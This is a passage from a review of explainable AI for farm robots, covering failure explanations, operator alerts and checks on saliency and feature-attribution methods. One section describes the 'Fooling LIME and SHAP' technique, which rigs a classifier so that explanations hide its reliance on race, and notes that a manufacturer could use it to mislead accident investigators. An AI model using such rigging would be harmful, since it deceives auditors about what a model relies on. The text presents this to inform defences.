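*Robot-supervised Learning of Crop Row Segmentation*, by Bakken, Ponnambalam and colleagues, describes the more explainable network, which labels every pixel as crop, lane or background. Ordinary code then finds the middle of the crop row, projects it onto the ground, fits a straight line and calculates the robot's heading and sideways offset. The mask, a coloured image of the labels, is therefore part of the steering calculation, whereas a saliency map is calculated separately afterwards. If the network labels weeds in the lane as crop,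 an operator can see the mistake in the mask and expect the robot to drift.

The researchers labelled the training pictures by using precise satellite positioning to project the known location of the rows onto them. They trained the network on 195 pictures from one row of a strawberry field and tested it on 46 from another. Its masks had an overlap score of 0.88 with hand-drawn ones, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.93 for a network trained on hand-drawn labels. The steering estimates were off by an average of 1.6 degrees and 4.6 centimetres, in a field with lanes 1.25 metres apart. The masks also helped with diagnosis. Some were shifted to one side, possibly because the robot was leaning, and this pattern would be hard to find in a list of steering angles. Crops and lanes looked clearly different in this field, so the results do not show how accurate the masks would be in a weedy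 one.

A later hybrid network outputs the heading directly, with an average error of 0.9 degrees on test data, and also displays a mask. If the heading no longer depends on the mask, a good mask does not guarantee good steering, and an operator would have to check both. None of the field trials of the three networks used the estimates to steer the robot or tested whether a farmer could use the masks.

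*Principal Feature Visualisation in Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Bakken, Kvam and colleagues, introduces a method that takes the feature maps for a batch of pictures, finds the three patterns that vary most across them, and shows these in red, green and blue. The method shows several features after one forward run, while Grad-CAM needs a separate backward run for each possible label. However, the colours have no direct connection to the network's decision.

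The researchers used it to find out why a network had classified a springer spaniel standing in water as a goose. They compared the picture with three correctly classified spaniels and three geese. The dog's head had the same colour as the other spaniels' heads, but its body lacked that colour and looked more like a goose's. They concluded that the water had probably hidden the features the network needed. A developer could compare the weedy row with fallen plants and clear rows in the same way, although the paper's examples are animals and everyday objects.

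### Heatmaps and examples in a vineyard study

Sequeira (2025), in *Design Principles for Explainable AI in Smart Farming*, compared explanations in a study with nine agronomy professionals. They had an average of 7.3 years' experience, and seven worked mainly with vines. The study, a master's dissertation written with a Portuguese winegrowers' association, is about disease diagnosis, not robot supervision.

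Each participant used three versions of a diagnostic tool in varying order. One gave only the diagnosis, one added a Grad-CAM heatmap, and one added a picture of a similar case with the same disease. The pictures showed a grape leaf, a potato leaf and an apple leaf. Participants thought aloud during remote sessions of about 45 minutes and filled in a questionnaire after each version. Sequeira also included wrong diagnoses to see which participants would reject them.

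| Measure | Diagnosis only | Heatmap | Similar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the decision (1–7) | 5.10 | 5.60 | 5.90 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.65 | 3.89 | 3.98 |
| Mental effort (1–9) | 2.78 | 2.89 | 2.56 |
| Participants' first choice | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Rejected the wrong diagnosis | 0% | 0% | 33% |

The heatmap raised confidence by half a point, but nobody who saw it rejected the wrong diagnosis. One participant mistook it for a temperature map. Sequeira warns that a persuasive picture can lead people to accept errors, and that heatmaps show where a model responds but not why. Of the participants who saw examples, 33% rejected the wrong diagnosis, but that is three people at most, and the others accepted it. Sequeira had planned for about 20 participants and does not treat the numbers as statistical evidence. The differences in trust and effort are small enough to be due to chance.

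Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a better result for heatmaps, which helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both gave the same answers. Developers often have to make that comparison, but an agronomist or a robot operator has one answer from one network and has to decide whether to act on it.

Examples may also help explain obstacles in a crop row, since most operators can recognise a fallen plant. They would help less with a locked wheel, because two robots that stopped for different reasons can look alike in pictures. Several participants also wanted to know what to do next, and one asked, "The disease has been identified, now what are we going to do?" Heatmaps and examples don't provide that guidance, and five of the nine participants proposed adding a chatbot.

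### Templates and trained text generators

The simplest way to put a reason into words is a template, a fixed sentence with gaps that software fills from the diagnosis: "Stopped at [time]. Right motor current [value] amps, limit [value]." The same data always produce the same message, and a technician can trace every value to the log. A template takes almost no computing, and a manufacturer can have it translated in advance. But somebody has to foresee each situation and write a sentence for it, and a wrong diagnosis produces a wrong message that reads as clearly as a correct one.

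A trained text generator learns from examples that pair a situation with an explanation. Das, Banerjee and Chernova built an early one to help people assist a robot after a fault. In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) used a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and produces text. They took successful runs of a simulated robot arm in 79 tasks and introduced seven kinds of error, like loosening the grip too early or turning the gripper to the wrong angle. This produced 49,000 picture-question pairs, with answers such as "No, The robot gripper rotated with an incorrect roll angle".

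AHA scored 10.3% higher than the next-best model, a version of GPT-4o with examples in its prompt, and it worked on real robots and tasks outside its training. Its training answers still limit the explanations it is likely to generate. All seven failure types in them describe the arm's movements, the order of its actions or its choice of object, not broken parts. If a joint seized, AHA might well report an incorrect angle, which would describe the movement correctly but not tell a technician what to repair. The detector for TerraSentia has the same problem with a locked wheel, although AHA's full sentence may sound more convincing than the detector's label.

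### Language models that read logs and pictures

A general language model can explain failures that nobody listed in advance, provided it receives the relevant evidence. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) supplies that evidence by turning camera pictures, sounds and the state of the gripper into timestamped lines of text. After the run, the language model GPT-4 checks whether the robot achieved each step of its plan. If a step failed, the software gives GPT-4 the log up to the first failed step and prompts it for the cause. If every step succeeded but the task failed, the software prompts it to identify what was wrong with the plan.

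In one example, a robot had to boil water. At 44 seconds it tried to put a pot on the stove, but its gripper was empty. The log contained the sound of something dropping at 36 seconds, so the model generated the explanation that the robot had dropped the pot on the way, which a picture of the stove alone could not have shown.

Human judges rated the explanations correct and informative for 88.4% of failed actions and 84.2% of faulty plans in simulation, where the software had perfect information about the objects. With a real arm in a toy kitchen, there were only 30 failures, and the figures were 68.8% (11 of 16) and 78.6% (11 of 14). The figure for failed actions with the real arm fell to 50% without sound, and to 6% (1 of 16) when ordinary picture captions replaced the structured log. Liu and colleagues note that REFLECT is less effective for failures of low-level control, which would probably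 include a slipping or locked wheel.

More recent work also suggests that the information given to a model matters as much as the model itself. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), a language model received information from an assistive robot's own software. It correctly explained every failure to locate an object, and 78.8% of the failures in which the robot's record of the situation did not meet the conditions for an action. Adding a dictionary of the robot's unusual terms raised the 78.8% to 92.4%. A vision-language model without the software's information did considerably worse in every test. A farm robot's log would need a similar dictionary, since a general model cannot interpret a manufacturer's fault codes without one.

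When only video is available, finding the cause of a failure is much harder than noticing it. *KITE* (Hosseinzadeh, Wong and Dayoub, 2026) selects the moments with the most movement and adds labels, times and a rough sketch of the scene from above. The table shows its results on multiple-choice questions about real robot arms.

| Model | Failure detected | Type identified | Point of failure found |
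|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 43% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83% | 38% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with KITE | 84% | 43% | 74% |
| The same with extra training | 89% | 58% | 77% |

An operator whose robot has stopped already knows that something is wrong, so the middle column matters most. Even the best model in that column is wrong four times in ten. *LabRobFail* (2026) found lower scores in chemistry laboratories for four general models that anyone can download. These models classified 31 to 42% of failures correctly and identified the right moment in 6 to 14% of cases. Most of the models in these tests are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

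Some reported gains are hard to interpret. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ARMOR, a model that revises its verdict and explanation over several rounds. It improved detection by up to 30% and reasoning quality by up to 100%, but another language model did the scoring. *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026) notes that researchers usually score explanations with a classifier or by their similarity to a reference text.

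An explanation can be worded almost exactly like the correct one and still be wrong. ROUGE-L, a common measure of similarity that Hosseinzadeh and colleagues also use, is higher when more words appear in the same order in both texts. If the correct explanation is "The robot stopped because the right wheel locked" and the model writes "left" instead of "right", seven of the eight words match and the score is 0.875 out of 1, but the technician inspects the wrong wheel.

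### How long the text takes

A robot can send a template message as soon as it stops, but a language model needs more time. In the boiling-water example, REFLECT sent the model six requests to check steps and a seventh to explain the failure. If each request took two seconds, the explanation would take 14 seconds. The amount of computation KITE needs grows with the number of selected pictures but not with the length of the video, so developers can shorten the wait by selecting fewer pictures.

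A fourteen-second wait hardly matters to a farmer who looks at the phone a few minutes later, but a worker standing next to the robot needs to know immediately whether it will move. A large model also usually runs on a remote server, which the robot cannot reach without a mobile connection. It therefore makes sense to send the template message first and add the generated text when it is ready.

### One alarm in three forms

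When the maize robot stopped in the weeds, its log recorded the time, the camera network's output of 0.81, the alarm limit of 0.50, a clear lidar scan and normal motor currents. It also saved the picture. These are three invented messages about that stop:

- **Template:** "Stopped at 10:42:07. Camera: blocked row, 0.81 (limit 0.50). Lidar: no obstacle within 1.8 metres. Motor currents normal."
- **Trained generator:** "The robot stopped because a fallen plant is blocking the row."
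- **Language model with the log and picture:** "The robot stopped at 10:42 because of dense, low weeds. The lidar found no obstacle, so the camera network probably misread them. The weeds have grown since last week's rain. It is safe to continue."

Every part of the template message is in the log. The other two messages contain statements with very different levels of support.

| Statement | Support in the recorded data |
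|---|---|
| A fallen plant is blocking the row | None: the label was "blocked row", and the picture shows weeds |
| There are dense, low weeds | The saved picture, which the operator can check |
| The robot stopped because of the weeds | Partial: the log links the stop to the camera, but not to the weeds |
| The lidar found no obstacle | The logged distances |
| The network probably misread the weeds | An inference from the disagreement between camera and lidar |
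| The weeds have grown since last week's rain | None |
| It is safe to continue | None |

The trained generator named a fallen plant because most of the blocked rows in its training examples contained one. The language model's inference about the misreading is correct here and is the most useful statement in any of the messages. The template has no equivalent statement, although an engineer could write one for when the camera and lidar disagree.

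An operator is most likely to act on the statement "It is safe to continue." The lidar scans above the weeds, so it would also miss a large stone hidden among them. An operator who restarted the robot because of that statement would be doing so even though no sensor had checked for such a stone.

Developers can reduce this risk by requiring a source for each statement. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues instruct their model to cite numbered pictures and times, which an operator could open and check. Software could remove any statement without such a citation or mark it as a guess. However, a citation does not prove that the statement follows from the picture, and developers need separate tests to check whether the generated text reflects what triggered the alarm.

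A language model may also give conflicting advice from the same log, such as "safe to continue" on Monday and "inspect before restarting" on Tuesday. The Lincoln project on explainable farm robots, described by AgriFoRwArdS CDT, plans to use language models but lists the reliability and repeatability of their output as open issues. Until these issues are resolved, templates are better for the alarm itself. A language model can answer the operator's follow-up questions, as long as it has no authority to declare the row safe.

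## Choosing what to tell the operator, and when

An alarm template has room for only a sentence or two, so its writer must choose the facts the operator needs most. When a robot stops in a maize row, the message could include the failed action, the cause, what the robot did just before, what it will do next, or what the operator should do. The most detailed comparison of such messages used a simulated household robot.

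### Five versions of one message

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested which information helps people without technical training to work out why a robot has failed and how to help it. A wheeled robot with one arm had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It could fail for six reasons: the object was too far away, too close to other objects, hidden or missing, or the robot was lost or had a faulty controller.

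The table shows what each of five groups read when the object was hidden, with the two longest messages paraphrased. The right-hand column gives invented examples for a maize robot with a stuck wheel.

| Content | Household robot | Maize robot (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | None | None |
| Failed action | "Robot could not find the object." | The robot could not drive on. |
| Failed action and cause | "Robot could not find the object because the object is hidden from view." | The robot could not drive on because its right wheel will not turn. |
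| Last completed action and failed action | The robot scanned the objects around it but could not find the right one. | The robot backed up half a metre but could not drive on. |
| All three | The robot scanned the objects around it but could not find the right one because it is hidden from view. | The robot backed up half a metre but could not drive on because its right wheel will not turn. |

Das and her co-authors recruited 80 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. They excluded ten who had answered everything correctly before seeing any explanation, which left 70, or 13 to 15 per group. Participants first watched three successful runs, then saw six failures without explanations and named the cause and a solution for each. They then did the same for twelve more failures, this time with their group's type of message. The researchers measured how much each person's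 F1 score improved between the two stages, separately for causes and solutions.

Including the cause made the clearest difference. People who were told the cause improved more at identifying failures than people who received no explanation (p = 0.001) or a message without the cause (p = 0.014). Messages with the last completed action also worked better than no explanation, but Das and colleagues do not report a significant advantage over messages without it. The message with all three elements scored highest. It also helped with failures that were not visible in the pictures, such as a faulty controller, and these failures are the closest match to a seized wheel.

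The results for choosing a solution were weaker. Neither the cause nor the last action had a significant overall effect, although messages that gave either one did better than no explanation. Someone who learns that a controller is faulty may still not know what to do about it.

*Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020) reported a stronger effect on solutions in an earlier experiment with 45 people. Those who read the cause of a failure chose better solutions than those who read only the failed action or nothing. But any explanation, even one that gave only the failed action, made people more confident and made the task feel easier. A manufacturer that tested its messages by asking farmers how confident they felt could therefore choose one that leaves out the cause.

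The 2021 paper also describes a neural network that writes the full message word by word from the robot's recorded state. The researchers trained it in the simulated kitchen and tested it in a simulated office with different objects. It produced exactly the right sentence 81.8% of the time. Some of its errors would have misdirected a helper, such as reporting that an object was too far away when the controller was faulty.

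In a second study, 41 people received generated messages, handwritten ones or none. Both kinds of message helped them identify causes, with no significant difference between them. Handwritten messages also helped people identify solutions, compared with no explanation (p = 0.038), but the effect of generated messages was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The groups of 12 to 15 people were too small to show that the two kinds are equally good. The researchers also trained ten networks and used the one that scored best on the same twelve office scenes that participants saw, so its messages would probably be less accurate in other scenes.

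These participants were online workers watching a simulation, with no crop or machine of their own at risk. Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld (2024) give some reason to trust online studies. In *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task*, they tested 24 people in person with a robot that moved blocks, and their results were consistent with an earlier online study. A more serious limitation for farms is that the household robot had only six possible causes of failure, all known in advance, each with a single correct solution. Das and colleagues left unknown causes to future work.

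### Three levels of awareness

Endsley's 1995 model divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) adapts these levels to specify what an autonomous system should show its operator. Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, including the chance of success and how uncertain that forecast is.

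By this standard, even the longest household message is incomplete. The completed and failed actions belong to level 1 and the cause to level 2, but nothing in the message covers level 3. A fuller message for the stuck wheel would also state whether the robot is about to move:

"The robot stopped in row 14, 60 metres from the north end. The right wheel is not turning and its motor drew 11 amps (limit 8). Backing up did not free it. The motors are off until someone restarts the robot."

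The levels don't always have to appear in that order. Chen and colleagues note that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. A worker in the next row should therefore learn first that the motors are off, while a farmer deciding whether to send a technician needs the cause.

The evidence for the model comes from military simulations. Chen, Barnes and colleagues reported that operators consistently performed better with more transparent systems. But extra information takes time to read. The 2014 report describes an air traffic control study in which displaying uncertainty helped, but adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve accuracy.

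### Cause or remedy first

A message could start with an instruction, such as "Increase torque", or with the robot's condition, such as "Right wheel not turning". An instruction is quicker to follow, and Das and colleagues cite earlier work in which robots got help more successfully when they told people what to do. But an instruction works only if the robot can identify the right remedy.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports a study in which 27 pilots flew simulated approaches while ice formed on the aircraft. One group had a display showing the aircraft's condition, another had a display that gave commands, and a third had no display. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots performed worse than those with no display, especially if the display gave commands or the icing conditions were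 unfamiliar.

On a farm, a message should usually state the condition first, then a check the operator can make. If the robot has misdiagnosed a seized wheel, "Right wheel not turning, check for a trapped stem" leads the operator to look at the wheel, where the mistake may become obvious, whereas "Increase torque" does not. In warnings to people nearby, however, "Keep clear" should come before any reason, because a false warning only makes them walk a few unnecessary steps.

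### Stating uncertainty

The software might report a 70% chance that the wheel has seized. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2014 that people find numerical probabilities like this confusing, and suggested ranges or graphics instead, although they describe the evidence as far from clear. A rise from 95% to 99% looks small, but the same rise can look much larger when expressed as odds, which go from 19:1 to 99:1. People also tend to take more risks when a choice is about avoiding a loss, so "3% chance of collision" and "97% chance of getting through" may lead to different decisions.

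Another option is to give the operator a count. In the weedy maize field where Ji and colleagues tested PAAD, the message could have been "7 of the last 15 alarms here were real". Studies have found mixed results on whether counts improve people's reasoning, but a count at least shows the operator how few alarms it is based on.

Showing the source of the doubt also helps. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which a display used green, yellow and red to mark the reliability of the information behind an automated recommendation. Under heavy workload, performance dropped less among people with this display than among people without it. On the maize robot, if a leaf covered the camera, the display might mark the camera red and the lidar green. The operator would then know to distrust the picture, which they could not learn from a figure of 70%.

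### How much detail, and for whom

The table gives one way to divide the record of a stop among the farmer, the remote supervisor and the technician.

| Person | Sent at once | Available on request |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer | Which robot, where, the cause in plain words, whether it will move | Live video, the map, what the robot has tried |
| Remote supervisor | Which robot, type of failure, whether anyone is nearby | Camera and lidar views, readings with their limits |
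| Technician | Suspected part, tools needed | Full log, software version, similar earlier stops |

The column on the right is there because operators do not want everything at once, although those in farm studies do ask for video on demand. In *Demand-Driven Transparency For Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, Vered, Howe and colleagues (2018) compared letting people choose which parts of a system's reasoning to see with making them go through all of it in a fixed order. Performance was the same, but choosing reduced workload and increased trust. The reduced workload is the better argument for letting operators choose, because more trust with no gain in performance is not necessarily an improvement.

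Two recent research platforms divide information in a similar way. *Agibot* (2026) describes a farm robot with a browser dashboard for video, speed, distances and controller data. The robot also has a display less than an inch across and a three-colour light for people without a connected phone or laptop. *AgriSense* (2026) describes a virtual greenhouse system with an app that shows measurements, maps and diagnostics but is not meant for real-time control. Both papers describe interface designs, so neither is evidence that the interfaces improve operators' decisions.

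### When the cause is unknown

If the software has only six possible explanations, it may choose one even when none fits. The opposite mistake is to present a symptom as a cause.

*Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) showed that a partial explanation of a failure can mislead people. In the study, 186 online participants watched videos of a real robot that was supposed to put a screw into a parts tray. In some videos the screw bin was empty. When the robot reported only that it could not complete its task, without explaining why, 24% of participants identified the cause, and 5% thought the robot had failed to detect screws that were in the bin. When it explained that it could not pick up a screw because it had not detected one, 38% identified the cause, but 52% thought there were undetected screws in the bin. When it named the actual cause, 63% identified it correctly.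 Across all the failures in the study, people who received the partial explanation were also more confident in their answers than people who received none.

"The robot stopped because the right wheel stopped" does not tell the operator why the wheel stopped. If the software cannot distinguish a seized wheel from a trapped one, the message should give both possibilities: "Right wheel not turning. Cause unknown: possibly a seized wheel or a trapped stem. The path ahead is clear. Look at the wheel before restarting." If the list of possible causes is also unreliable, the software should leave it out and give only the readings.

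### Stop first, explain afterwards

Since PAAD gives at most three seconds' warning, the robot has to stop before anyone can read an explanation. The stop command should run separately from the explanation software, so a crash or delay in one does not affect the other. A short template message can go out with the stop command, while pictures, feature attributions and generated text can wait until the operator asks for them.

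LeMasurier and colleagues also studied timing. The version of their robot that named the cause checked its assumptions during the task and reported the problem before attempting an action that would fail. The other two versions reported it only after failing. On a seven-point scale for appropriate timing, participants rated the early message 5.5, the late message with a partial reason 4.4, and the late message with no reason 3.8. The early message also had better content, so the study does not show how much of its higher rating came from timing. The two late messages came at the same point in the task but received different ratings, which suggests that people judge a message's timing partly by how useful the message is.

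A message can also come too early. One participant thought a delay was reasonable if the robot was using it to solve the problem. In a maize row, a leaf blocking the camera may move away within a second, and a message to the farmer's phone would waste their attention. The robot could change the colour of its light immediately for anyone nearby, wait or back up if that is safe, and message the farmer only if it is still stuck after perhaps 20 seconds. Long silences are less acceptable. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a study of people working with a robot, those who rated freezing as the worst failure mostly complained that it disrupted the task, while others did not mind short pauses that required nothing of them.

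The operator also has to notice the message. Ezeagba, Glazebrook and Mann (2025) tested 25 people who supervised a simulated driverless sprayer, in *Perception of bimodal warning cues during remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines*. In a quiet setting, participants responded faster to a visual warning combined with a touch signal than to one combined with sound. With tractor noise in the background, the difference was not significant, although noise might be expected to mask the sound. Participants preferred the touch signal, so vibration is a sensible default for urgent alerts on a phone. The study did not measure whether people understood the warnings.

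### Repeated alarms

An explanation that helps operators at the first alarm may only irritate them by the tenth. *RFM-HRI* (2026) studied people's reactions to a medical robot that repeatedly failed to fetch items. Confusion decreased over the trials, but frustration increased, and 63.9% of participants preferred the robot to tell them what had gone wrong. Chen and colleagues add that frequent false alarms can lead operators to stop using automation. Neither source measured these effects over weeks of farm work.

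More than half of PAAD's alarms in the weedy test field were false. A safer rule than combining all the alarms there into one message, which would also hide the real ones, is to combine only the stops that the robot has already resolved. That message could read, "Five short stops for leaves in the last ten minutes, all cleared." If the robot is still stuck, the operator would get a separate message that starts with what is new, such as "The right wheel is not turning. The robot has stopped again in row 14."

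The summary is still useful because it shows a pattern that single alarms do not. If the robot stops for leaves 40 times in a morning, the farmer might raise the camera, choose another field or send the robot out earlier in the season. Alarms about people should never be summarized or muted, however many there have been.

### Several robots per person

At the rate in PAAD's ordinary test field, one alarm every five minutes, five robots would produce about one alarm a minute. If each took 30 seconds to handle, the operator would spend half the day on alarms. At the rate in the weedy field, five robots would produce an alarm every 12 seconds, too many to manage however they were worded.

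*Examining Audio Communication Mechanisms for Supervising Fleets of Agricultural Robots* (Kamboj, Ji and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) tested how much information an alert should contain. Thirteen people from a university each supervised five simulated crop robots while solving word-search puzzles. Each run included 15 failures: five row collisions, five obstacles and five blockages that needed a person in the field. The system either announced these with tones, short phrases such as "Error at red" or full sentences, or made no sound. The participant then chose a robot and spoke the matching command, such as "Reverse and retry".

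| Alert | Easy to diagnose and fix (1–7) | Overwhelming (1–7) | Puzzle words found per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases | 6.54 | 1.85 | 1.73 |
| Full sentences | 5.85 | 3.00 | 1.56 |
| Tones | 5.54 | 2.62 | 1.49 |
| No sound | 3.85 | 4.62 | 1.44 |

Participants significantly preferred short phrases to both tones and sentences, but the differences in puzzle performance could easily be due to chance. They may have disliked sentences partly because the system did not register commands they gave before a sentence had finished, so they had to repeat them. A text message would not cause that problem.

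The longest message worked best for Das and colleagues, whose participants had to work out an unfamiliar cause. Kamboj and colleagues instead gave people a list that matched each type of failure to one command, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. An operator with several robots needs both short and full messages, at different moments. A phrase such as "Robot 3, row 14, wheel stuck" is enough to decide which robot to deal with first, and the full explanation can appear when the operator selects that robot. If two robots are stopped at once, the software should put the one with a person nearby at the top of the list, even if the other stopped earlier.

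### Weak connections

The evidence on connectivity comes from rules and designs, not experiments with operators. CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary by the European association of farm machinery manufacturers, explains that under the new EU rules a lost connection to a remote control must not lead to a dangerous situation. The robot's own computer therefore has to detect faults and stop the robot. It should also write the short message, so that a person standing next to the robot can read the reason for the stop on a small display even when the network is down.

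Short messages also get through a weak connection sooner. At 50 kilobits per second, 200 characters of text take about 0.03 seconds to send, while a 200-kilobyte picture takes 32 seconds. The robot should send the text first and the picture only if the operator asks for it. If the connection fails, the robot should store its messages and send them later, marked with their original times. Otherwise a farmer who receives "Person nearby, stopped" at 11:05 might not realise that it describes the situation at 10:42.

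Silence is the bigger risk. Chen and colleagues distinguish compliance (acting on an alert) from reliance (taking no precautions when there is no alert). A farmer who relies on the robot in this sense will assume that planting is going well when no alerts arrive, although the robot may have been stuck and out of contact for an hour. The robot cannot report that it has lost its connection, so the farmer's app has to do it. If the robot normally reports every 30 seconds, the app could show "No contact since 10:40, last seen in row 14" after several missed reports. The farmer would then know where to start looking, though not whether the robot had failed.

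## Checking that an explanation is true

On dry ground, a slipping wheel throws up dust, which a laser scanner records as a scatter of short distances. If a maize robot's network learned to detect slipping from recordings made in a dry August, when nearly every slip raised dust, it could score well by responding to the dust and ignoring the wheels. It could then miss a slip after rain, or raise a false alarm when a passing tractor stirred up dust.

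When this robot stops with a slipping wheel, the message "Scattered short laser distances, probably dust" is faithful because it reports what raised the alarm, but it may lead the operator to clean the scanner and restart. The message "Right wheel slipping" gives the physical cause, but an operator who thinks the detector raised the alarm for that reason will rely on it in wet fields, where it doesn't work. Developers therefore have to check separately whether a message is faithful and whether it gives the right physical cause. They can check faithfulness by changing the readings the detector receives and recording how its score responds, but somebody has to look at the wheel to confirm the cause.

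Maged and colleagues warn that a pattern in sensor data may come from something nobody measured. They also distinguish explaining a detector's alarm from explaining a fault that an expert found without a detector. In the second case, the explanation software has to fit a substitute model to the data. A technician who finds a worn tyre and runs this software on the robot's log may learn which readings go with worn tyres, but not why the robot stopped.

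Developers should also check that explanations are stable, meaning that the stated reason stays the same when the readings barely change. If a centimetre of noise in the laser distances changes the reason from dust to high motor current while the alarm score stays at 0.9, an operator cannot rely on either reason. LIME can be unstable even without noise, because it tests randomly altered copies of the input, which may differ on each run. Rashid made LIME's explanations of pictures steadier by spreading the altered copies evenly over the possible combinations of hidden regions. But a stable reason can still be false, since a template that always gives dust as the reason is stable even when the cause is something else.

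### Saliency maps from a scrambled network

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If scrambling the weights leaves a saliency map unchanged, the map cannot show what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input image, and comparing each new map with the original.

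Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not. Guided backpropagation traces the score back to single pixels and drops negative contributions on the way. Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM, and Selvaraju and colleagues had used this combination to highlight a tiger cat's stripes. The maps that stayed the same, and so failed the check, looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without any training.

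In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero. The positive and negative areas changed in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, but these maps still showed the outline of the digit, so an analyst could easily have accepted them.

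On the maize robot, a sharp outline of a weed could therefore appear even if the network had learned nothing about weeds. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. Grad-CAM passed, but on one measure of visual structure its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from methods that failed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of the result, because the outcome of the test depends on the pictures and the task. The researchers made pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from those for a random network, so it passed. This is a good reason to test a method on the task at hand instead of relying on a general verdict. A developer could put a fallen stem and a patch of weeds in the same picture, train the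 network to respond to the stem, and see which one the map highlights.

Researchers have since applied the original tests to other kinds of network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies them to networks that locate and label objects, which are closer to what a farm robot needs for spotting people. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses weight scrambling as a routine check on a new image classifier, whose maps changed greatly, as they should.

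### When two methods give different reasons

A developer who doubts one attribution may run a second method and get a different answer. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into this. The interviewees expected the methods to agree on the most important inputs, their order, and whether each one raised or lowered the score, but not to produce matching numbers.

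Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations, A and B, have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Suppose two methods explain why a robot stopped. One ranks wheel speed, motor current and forward distance as the most important inputs, in that order, and the other ranks wheel speed, forward distance and battery voltage. The lists share two of their three inputs, so feature agreement is 0.67. Only wheel speed has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement, a stricter measure, is 0.33.

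The researchers compared six explanation methods on criminal records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. For the news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For the photographs, LIME and a Shapley method scored whole regions of the picture, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. The size of the regions may not explain the whole gap, because the methods were different too. But disagreement also tended to grow with the number of inputs and the complexity of the model, which is another reason to give a field robot's detector a few grouped inputs.

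In a follow-up survey, data scientists had to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. Farmers are unlikely to do better, so a robot's screen should not show them two conflicting explanations and leave them to choose.

When two explanation methods disagree, neither is necessarily wrong. For the locked wheel, the Shapley calculation gave each reading 0.40 and LIME with a narrow setting gave 0.58. Both results were correct, but they measure slightly different things. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. This would make a display more consistent, but methods that share a weakness can still agree on a false reason.

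### Explanations that a developer can rig

LIME and the usual Shapley software can be fooled because both feed the detector altered readings, many of which could never occur on a working robot. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this with a classifier that judged real records purely by a sensitive attribute, such as whether a defendant was African American, but judged altered records by an unrelated, harmless feature. A separate model, trained to tell real records from altered ones, switched between the two rules.

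On the criminal records, LIME ranked the harmless feature first for every defendant in the test set, although race alone had determined the real decisions. SHAP, the Shapley method, ranked race below first place for 84% of defendants, or 67% when the researchers spread the deception over two harmless features. The classifier rigged to fool SHAP no longer matched the openly biased one on every real record, agreeing with it on 75 to 91% of decisions across the three datasets.

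A manufacturer could use the same trick to hide from an accident investigator that a detector ignores one of its sensors. Honest developers face the milder problem that an explanation based on impossible sensor readings may describe behaviour the robot never shows in a field.

When the classifier could not reliably tell altered records from real ones, the attack failed and both methods ranked race first. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by taking replacement readings from real recordings and changing linked signals together. An investigator should also choose the replacements independently of the manufacturer. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack, but replaying real stops is a more direct check.

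### Shapley values for inputs that did not matter

Even exact Shapley values can mislead when the detector was not built to fool the explanation method. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) calls an input irrelevant if it belongs to none of the smallest sets of inputs that guarantee a decision whatever the other inputs are. It shows that an irrelevant input can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one.

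In an invented example, a robot stops if somebody presses the remote stop button, or if wheel speed is low while motor current is high and position is unchanged. Suppose it stops with all three readings abnormal and the button not pressed. The readings guarantee the stop whether or not the button is pressed, so the button is irrelevant.

To calculate the button's Shapley value, assume that every combination of the four inputs is equally likely. If none of the readings is known, learning that nobody pressed the button lowers the chance of a stop from 9/16 to 2/16, a drop of 7/16. With one, two or three readings known to be abnormal, the drop is 6/16, 4/16 or 0. The button's value is minus the average of these:

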